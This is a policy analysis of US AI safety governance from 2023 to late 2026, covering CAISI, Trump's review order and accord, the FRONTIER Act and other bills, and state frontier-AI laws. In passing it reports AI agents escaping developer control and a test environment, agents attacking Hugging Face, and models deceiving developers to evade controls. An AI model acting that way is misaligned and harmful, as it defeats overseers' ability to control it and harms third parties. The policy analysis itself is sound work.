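The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Biden signed his order, and placed it inside NIST. The institute had broad aims, as the CSIS paper described, but it could not demand a model from a company or stop a release, so it needed companies' consent to access their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let its staff test major new models before and after release.

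In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety", but its testing continued. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reported in June 2026 that CAISI had voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release, mainly for risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. The firm traced the process back to the Biden administration. The institute had largely dropped its interest in individual rights, however, leaving a narrower idea of safety centered on misuse and national security.

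Kelly was right when she said in December 2024 that the institute would survive, but it has had a bad 2026. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November report by the Associated Press, the center's director lost his job in April within days of getting it. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. The center's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By then OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

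The same report relies on two unnamed former officials for its most serious claim, that the White House recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or bury findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Either could happen, but without published reports, outsiders would struggle to tell which. Test results that stay inside government can still help officials prepare for a dangerous model, but Congress and the public would have to take the administration's word that a model was safe.

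The center changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump decided in September 2026 that the government should stop using the term "artificial intelligence". It is still better known as CAISI.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

After seventeen months in which the administration's main message was deregulation, Trump signed an order on reviewing advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's overview, describes the order as apparently a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May, and PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reported that Trump worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead. He signed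 the order in private on 2 June. By then, the proposed period for government review had been cut from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the number 14409. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security Department's cybersecurity agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review in several steps:

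1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations, and the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on falls into that group.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
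4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could offer much less and still take part. The order does not specify what happens if the NSA finds a model dangerous. It states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves biological and chemical risks to CAISI's separate agreements.

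The order also moves authority away from the Commerce Department, which was Biden's main channel to developers. Commerce is one of several offices that the lead agencies must consult, and an intelligence agency decides which models count. This would suit Republicans who see AI mainly as a security matter. The intelligence role isn't entirely new, because Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 had asked the NSA to develop classified cyber tests. The change also makes the review harder for outsiders to follow. On 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praised the administration's general efforts but asked Trump to publish the framework. Agencies had kept it confidential, so people who support government testing could not see its terms.

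Lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) argue that the order is voluntary only in form, because it creates "significant institutional architecture" such as the NSA's tests and a government-run review window. They have a point, since once officials have tests, staff and working relationships with developers, a later president or Congress could make the review compulsory without first having to set one up. The firm also calls this the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before release, which is hard to reconcile with the testing CAISI was already doing.

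### Hoax, accord and task force

In mid-September 2026 Trump rejected guardrails other than a strong president, and he went on to call AI risk a hoax. But on 29 September he had six company leaders to lunch at the White House and signed an agreement with them on the safety of frontier models. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

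In the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to make sure they don't break into computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently, and a committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal, a conservative outlet, printed much of the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, including the line that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That line seems inconsistent with Trump's other statements.

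The accord has no legal force for now. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it brought no new regulatory requirements. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) described Vice President Vance that day praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also doesn't set up a common auditor or a single way of testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) had complained the same month that claims about AI safety rested entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they had picked. The accord makes outside tests more likely but still lets companies pick who does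 them.

Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments, in July 2023, from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Trump's version is more detailed about who inside a company is responsible. But Biden's order added a compulsory reporting duty three months later, while Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista, even though some industry leaders have asked for it.

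On 29 September, Trump also signed Order 14434, which tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) found that the order puts no obligations on private parties and changes no statute. It requires a White House adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, but only Congress could adopt one. Under the current definition, in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, AI is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans have set. Laws that rely on this definition might no longer cover some systems if it were narrowed, so the proposal deserves more attention than the change of vocabulary.

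On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The announcement did not specify its powers. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* later described a charter that gives the group 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes that the group examine whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Like the duty Trump repealed in 2025, which concerned test results, this requirement would compel developers to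 share safety information.

Clayton, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has said he expects AI oversight to develop through dialogue, citing the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out risk models with the financial industry. But both of those agencies can punish firms that break their rules, while CAISI and the task force can't. Two House Democrats raised related doubts about the initiative, though neither objected to its aims. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would lead to real protections or only good publicity.

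On 16 October, a month after the president called AI risk a hoax, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past the limits set by its operator. Cases in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving don't count. The definition, which CAISI helped to write, therefore addresses one of the more extreme AI risks, that systems will escape human control on their own. The guidance advises companies to prepare on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their restrictions.

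The accord now also has deadlines. Members of the task force met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) relays the White House's account. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines make it possible to check whether a company has done what it promised, at least if it tells the public. When the ABC News report appeared in November, the administration hadn't explained how it would monitor the promises.

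Agency actions probably matter more to companies than Trump's posts do. The posts may matter more to voters, since few people will read guidance on incident response and many will have seen their president call the danger a hoax.

### Did the substance survive?

The substance of Biden's policy arguably survived under new names. The government still tests frontier models before release, requires safeguards for its own high-impact uses of AI, and asks leading companies for safety promises. The record can also be read as the end of binding duties for developers, who now face only voluntary commitments.

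The second reading is right about developers, but it can make Biden's system sound stricter than it was. Government testing was voluntary under both presidents. Biden's system did require developers to report to the government, but that duty lasted fifteen months, and the Commerce Department never finished the detailed rule it had proposed to make reporting routine. Since the duty ended in January 2025, federal policy no longer requires a developer that finds its new model can help someone build a weapon to tell the government before release. This is a real loss because voluntary sharing is least reliable when the result is embarrassing and a competitor is close behind.

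The first reading fits the rules for federal agencies well, but it doesn't fit the order of events for frontier models. The administration created the June 2026 review itself, rather than keeping it from Biden's term. It did so after a long stretch of promoting deregulation, when models had become better at hacking, and it turned to the accord after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. So a Republican White House came to share some of its predecessor's concerns because of what the technology did. This may be a more durable basis for agreement than a shared statement of principles, since the dangers will presumably keep coming, but it also means that safety can lose priority when no new dangers are in the news.

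In terms of the four parts of agreement, the two administrations shared the aim of preventing catastrophic misuse but differed on its priority, as the cut from 90 days to 30 suggests, and on means wherever private companies were involved. Before the 2024 election, Brookings forecast fewer duties for developers but continued concern about extreme harms, which has proved largely accurate. The stricter standard is that a president who repeals safeguards should replace them with similarly strong ones. By that standard, the claim of a consensus holds for most of the rules on federal agencies but not for those on developers.

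These documents come from a handful of people around two presidents, so they can't show what most Republicans or Democrats in Congress would accept. They are also as easy to cancel as Biden's order was, and some lawmakers want to protect at least CAISI from that. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee advanced Republican Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law in June 2026.

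## Votes and bills in Congress

Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law is one of dozens of AI bills with sponsors from both parties. Kelly pointed to such a bill as a sign of consensus, but supporting one may commit a legislator to a great deal or to almost nothing.

### How much each kind of support commits

A public statement commits a legislator less than a bill or a vote does. She can say that AI must be safe without naming a rule, a cost or an agency, so statements are mostly evidence about aims. They are stronger evidence when they contradict her party's leader.

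Cosponsoring a bill is stronger evidence, because a bill has to spell out duties and name someone to enforce them. But it still commits a member to little, since party leaders decide which bills reach the floor and she can cosponsor a strict bill expecting never to vote on it. Sponsors also like to recruit a colleague from the other party to make a bill look moderate, so a bill with one Republican and one Democratic sponsor is weak evidence of support in either party. The number of cosponsors from each party is better evidence.

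A roll-call vote is better evidence than either, because everyone present has to choose, including members who have never thought much about AI. But leaders decide which bills get a vote, as they do in the states, and a lopsided result may mean only that voting no would have looked bad.

### Intimate images, chatbots and children

The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and NOTUS cites the result as a sign that bipartisanship on AI is not entirely dead. The act bans the publication of intimate images without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a victim complains. Melania Trump, the first lady, campaigned for it, and the president signed it in May 2025. (The Senate's 99 to 1 vote that July against a moratorium on state AI laws was about as one-sided, but it was about who may regulate AI.)

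Bills on chatbots and children also have sponsors from both parties. Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the GUARD Act in the Senate in October 2025. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and require companies to check users' ages. National Law Review expects children's online safety and limits on chip exports to be among the AI topics with the best odds in the next Congress.

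Republicans who otherwise want little regulation still support protections for children. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes a plan to turn Trump's order for a single national rulebook into law. Its list of those the law should protect puts children ahead of "creators, conservatives, and communities".

The narrowness of these harms can't fully explain the agreement between the parties, since discrimination by hiring software is also a narrow harm and it divides them. Fake nude images have an identifiable victim, and legislators already thought it wrong to spread such pictures before software could make them. A duty to delete an image after a complaint doesn't depend on a forecast of what future models will be able to do. It also doesn't slow the training of new models, so it is hard to argue that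 it helps China. And it doesn't reopen an old dispute between the parties, as a rule on race in hiring does.

The White House supported the Take It Down Act, so Republicans never had to choose between the bill and their president. The vote therefore doesn't show whether bipartisan agreement would hold if he opposed a bill. It is also little evidence of agreement on frontier models, because a legislator can vote to remove fake images and still think compulsory testing is a waste of time.

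### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a better test, because it would impose binding duties on the leading AI companies and Trump's administration has opposed such duties. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

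That provision divided Democrats. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), two Democrats besides Trahan supported the draft. But the co-chairs of the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy said that it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". One of them, California Democrat Ted Lieu, had led the House's bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte in 2024. Two technology trade groups backed the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the country's main union federation, were among the critics of its limits on states.

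The authors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety part on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as the bill's first sponsors. By mid-November it had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the developer:

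- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order, must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it deploys it. It must also tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and submit to an independent audit every year. It must report catastrophic risks even from models that it uses only internally.
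- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, a company must in addition hire an independent verification organization. The government licenses these organizations, and they can see the company's unredacted records at any time.

The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It might do this by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception may count as a reportable incident before anyone is hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

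If a verification organization finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, and it can continue only if the secretary makes a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge the order in court. A company that defies an order faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful defiance is a crime.

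These powers go well beyond Biden's order, yet three House Republicans sponsored them. They also sponsored the creation of a Commerce official who could make rules and license auditors. The three are exceptions to the expectation that Republicans stop supporting a bill when it goes beyond disclosure, but they are only three of more than 200 Republicans in the House.

Other provisions of the bill probably helped win them over. It exempts small developers and treats a model's catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Its emergency procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also stop states from adding their own rules in the areas it covers.

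*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes sponsors who support the bill for different reasons. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that it spared startups. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step. But the reasons don't divide neatly by party. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted openness about incidents because an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, was glad to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork".

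Outside experts liked the bill more than they had liked the draft. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

### Trahan's rewrite

The two authors now differ most clearly over the clause on state laws. Section 9(b) of the July bill barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the areas of independent audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. It targeted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. General laws, rules for companies that use AI but don't develop it, and laws protecting minors would survive.

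On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary that replaces this with "floor preemption", which would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues say the new disclosure and audit duties she proposes concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

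The extra duties go further than the ones Obernolte had already accepted, but they are of the same kind. His office had presented the bill as a way "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations", and the new clause on state laws reverses that aim. The clause is therefore the more likely reason he has not signed on, though he may also object to the rules on self-improvement. If the clause is the main reason, the two legislators agree on aims and most of the means but disagree about states' authority to regulate AI.

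The election also changed how much Trahan needs Republicans. In July, any bill had to get past a Republican speaker, and she could offer his party a national standard that overrode state laws. Mollenkamp, who covered the June draft for Roll Call, noted that the override had already brought Trahan significant pushback. From January, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without any Republicans. All pending bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so she would have to reintroduce hers anyway. She would still need Republicans in the Senate, and she may find them harder to recruit without Obernolte's name on the bill.

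At least one Republican accepts a federal floor. On the same day as Trahan's new summary, Celeste Maloy of Utah and Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and Maloy praises it for leaving room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". A Republican who wants to protect her state's powers can reach the same position as a Democrat who wants stricter rules.

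Some conservative and progressive groups have also campaigned together. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and a federal floor. The signers included the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the progressive Public Citizen. If legislators take cues from such groups, a joint letter is useful because a Republican can't easily dismiss it as the other side's project.

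### Other bills on frontier models

Several other proposals cover similar ground with different tools. The table sets them beside the two already described.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties or powers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Developers must put advanced models through a federal testing program before release | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, not law |
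| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D), and two more from each party at introduction | Audits, incident reports, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | In House committee while Trahan rewrites it |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Safety frameworks, incident reports, penalties, power to stop dangerous models | Outline only |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down, and the government may order it | Lieu plans to push it in the next Congress |
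| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Lawsuits against developers and operators of AI agents that hack | Proposed in the Senate, not law |
| Cantwell's framework | Cantwell (D) | Enforceable standards, audits before release, incident reports | Principles only |

Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy, forbid developers to release an advanced model without taking part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The FRONTIER Act is less strict in this respect because it lets developers release a model unless an official steps in. Hawley also wrote the bill on AI agents with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, and opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because Hawley, a Republican, accounts for much of the Senate's bipartisan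 record on AI safety, counting each bipartisan bill as separate evidence exaggerates how many Republicans are involved.

The agent bill relies on lawsuits, so a Republican who dislikes new agencies might find it easier to support. Nobody would have to predict which models are dangerous, but lawsuits would come only after someone was harmed, and a company can't compensate everyone for a catastrophe. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is similar. According to National Law Review, it would make developers liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person, and would leave state law in place.

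Lieu's bill calls for a working off switch, which sounds hard to oppose. The dispute would be over who gets to use it, because the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. National Law Review groups the bill with bipartisan proposals, but Crowell & Moring names only Lieu.

Maria Cantwell's framework has no Republican partner, but she is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate commerce committee in January. The framework has six principles, and the central ones are enforceable safety standards written by NIST, independent audits before release, and prompt reports of incidents such as losing control of an AI agent. With Cantwell as chair, the committee could hold hearings and vote on these ideas without Republican support. The audits before release are likely to be contentious because Trump's June 2026 order ruled out compulsory approval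 of new models.

### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

The House caucus launched on 19 November with Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, as co-chairs. A caucus is an informal group that can't send a bill to the floor. This one plans to draft and endorse bills and have experts brief members after serious AI incidents, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026).

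The AI safety caucus's listed members, including the co-chairs, are 21 Democrats and 8 Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, found the number of Republicans notable given the White House's steadfast opposition to regulating AI. Three of the eight represent Utah, which has only four House seats, so Republican support is less widespread than the total suggests.

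The caucus defines its subject as catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security, and leaves out discrimination. Ball thought Republicans could accept this sort of safety. The caucus's members agree less about remedies. They include Obernolte, who wants a single national standard, and Greg Casar and Ro Khanna, Democrats who support a ban on superintelligence. Moran said that AI "should not be a partisan issue", but some of his colleagues treat it as one.

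### How members of Congress talk about AI

Most members have not joined a caucus or sponsored a frontier bill, so finding out what they think requires other evidence. In about June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS collected public statements and proposed bills from as many members as she could, and classified the members as generally critical of AI, generally positive, or mixed. She then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 others sent statements, and she adjusted her labels in response.

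Mathur found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members, though her party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and 3 independents) add up to 255. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive about AI and fewer than 15% were critical. Among Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive. She concluded that views of AI in Congress now largely follow party lines.

In 2024, all 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on the House AI task force backed a 253-page report. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that much of the bipartisanship had since "ground to a halt", and he blamed Trump's hands-off approach. His account fits the idea that parties move apart once a president signals a position, although he is not a neutral source.

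Mathur called her method inherently subjective and warned that the statements she found might not capture a member's full views. She added that very few members support or oppose AI unconditionally. Her first version put a dozen more Democrats in the critical group, but she moved them after their press staff objected that the label was too simple. Dave Min of California, for example, had warned of "a revolution on our hands". She moved him to mixed after he sent her a statement that also praised AI's exciting innovation. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member described as very positive. Democrats may therefore be more critical of AI than her final figures show, or at least less willing to say so.

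A larger problem for anyone interested in safety is that the labels mix attitudes to AI with positions on infrastructure and on who should regulate. A Republican could earn a positive label by calling for faster data center permits, whether or not he wants frontier models tested, and a Democrat could earn a critical one by sponsoring a bill to protect state AI laws. Obernolte, for example, is enthusiastic about AI and still wants audits. Mathur also did her study before the Hugging Face attack in July, which several Republicans later gave as a reason to act. Her study shows that the parties talk about AI very differently, but it probably overstates how far apart they are on preventing catastrophes.

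### The votes a bill will need in 2027

Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives. If all of them vote for a bill, it needs the following Republican votes.

| Hurdle | Votes required | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 | 259 to 262 | None |
| Ending a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
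| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 to 262 | 28 to 31 |

The ranges allow for the three House races still undecided in late November. An override requires two-thirds of those voting, so absences would lower the numbers slightly.

A veto is harder to override in the Senate, where a bill would need the votes of a quarter of Republicans, compared with about one in six in the House. Abolishing the filibuster would help Democrats only with bills that Trump is willing to sign. They would no longer need four Republican senators to pass a bill, but they would need eleven to override his veto.

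Full Democratic support is an optimistic assumption. National Law Review reports that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability, taxation and whether AI companies should need a federal charter, as banks do. Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republican votes needed by one.

Mathur's figures allow a rough guess at where those Republicans might come from. If fewer than 15% of Republicans in the new Congress are critical of AI, that is at most six senators and around 25 representatives. Six senators would be enough to end a filibuster, but neither number is enough to override a veto. Her label is a poor guide to how a member would vote on frontier safety, and Republicans outside the critical group could also support an override, but a good number of them would have to. Twelve House Republicans have put their names to the caucus, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, or the cross-party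 letter and transparency bill of September. Even if all twelve returned in January and voted to override a veto, supporters would still need at least 16 more.

Democrats can investigate AI companies without Republican votes. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier AI companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. When their party takes over the committees, they will also be able to issue subpoenas, so Congress may learn much more about these incidents before it can agree on a law.

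### Is the agreement only in words?

Congress has considered many AI bills but passed few, so a skeptic could say that members agree on AI safety only when they don't have to act on it. The summer of 2026 partly supports this view. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of Obernolte and Trahan's package passed the House science committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The package included measures like research funding and teacher training, which should be easier to pass than emergency powers over AI companies. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December, but by the end of November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act instead.

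Most members had no chance to vote, so the delay alone doesn't show that they were insincere. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that seven Democrats and three Republicans sent a separate letter asking the House to take up AI oversight bills immediately. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* lists one of the bills they wanted, from Beyer, Jacobs and Republican Mike Lawler of New York. The bill would make AI companies publish information about their training data and algorithms.

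Johnson had said on television a few days earlier that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the industry to write the rules, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*. He then canceled a day of votes, and the House left for the midterm campaign. So the clearest disagreement was with the Republican leadership. We don't know how many other Republicans shared Johnson's view, because he never held a vote on it.

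The three Republicans who signed the letter also took a political risk. The letter is dated 15 September, the day after Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, and members rarely gain by contradicting their own president seven weeks before an election.

Congress moves faster on AI when its leaders want something. Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026) describes a bill to speed up approvals for projects on federal lands, including data centers and renewable energy. Its sponsors introduced it in September, and the Senate passed it on 20 November by 62 to 33, with 14 Democrats and one independent in favor. The House began debating it on 1 December. The FRONTIER Act, meanwhile, stayed in committee. The comparison is imperfect, because BAAJA offered something to both parties and to several industries. Still, Congress acted after the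 election on a bill that would help companies build data centers sooner, which suggests that AI safety has had a lower priority, even among members who sincerely want it.

From January, a Republican speaker will no longer be able to keep such bills off the House floor. A vote on compulsory audits or incident reports would put every House Republican on record for the first time. If Democrats bring up a bill written with Republican partners, a party-line vote would be strong evidence against a consensus. But Democrats could also write a bill mainly to embarrass Republicans, who might then vote against it for reasons that have little to do with AI safety.

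## State laws and the dispute over federal preemption

No federal bill on frontier models has reached the floor of either chamber, but legislators in California, New York and Illinois have already voted on laws that impose many of the same duties. Democrats run all three states, so Texas, Utah and Florida, where Republicans govern, are better evidence of what Republicans would pass. State laws also matter to Congress because much of the argument over a federal law is about whether it should override them.

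### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first. SB 1047 would have made developers test whether their models could enable critical harm. It passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 15 (CalMatters, 2024), but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He then convened a group of experts to propose a new framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The bill's successor, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, mostly requires disclosure.

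According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), the California law requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law bars retaliation against employees who report a serious danger, and it allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties.

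New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that it "harmonizes directly with existing rules" in California, since both laws require developers to publish their frameworks and report incidents to the state. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template.

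Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor, a requirement that California and New York considered and dropped. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, and the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 included a third-party review, according to WXXI News (2025). The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. California took up auditing again in 2026, in SB 813 and AB 1405.

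*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote California's SB 53, called the bill's passage bipartisan. The vote totals don't show whether any Republicans supported it. The final votes were 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Democrats held 60 of the 80 Assembly seats and 30 of the 40 Senate seats, so they could have supplied every yes vote.

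In May, the Senate had approved an early version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. The California Legislature's *SB 53* lists the three senators who didn't vote, and all were Democrats, so every Republican voted for it. At that point, the bill mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added a duty for developers to publish safety plans. When a committee voted on the stricter bill that month, one Republican voted yes and three didn't vote, according to Plural Policy's *Vote on SB 53* (2025). Bills in California need a majority of all members, so not voting has the same practical effect as voting no. Republican support seems to have weakened as the bill gained duties for developers, although open opposition remained small.

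Illinois is better evidence of agreement. Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that the bill passed 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Gadget Review isn't an authoritative source for roll calls, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) also describes the House vote as unanimous and the Senate vote as nearly unanimous. Democrats hold 78 seats in the Illinois House and 40 in the Senate, so if the totals are right, at least 32 of the 40 House Republicans and 12 of the 19 Senate Republicans voted to require audits of AI companies.

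This goes against the expectation that Republicans will withdraw their support when a bill moves from disclosure to outside checks. Amendments to the bill may help explain their support. According to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, the amendments addressed concerns from Senate Republicans and from Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers. They clarified what an audit should include, protected proprietary information and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. A minority party also gives up little by supporting a bill that will pass anyway. But the Republicans in Illinois could have abstained, as several in California did, and most voted yes.

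### Texas, Utah and Florida

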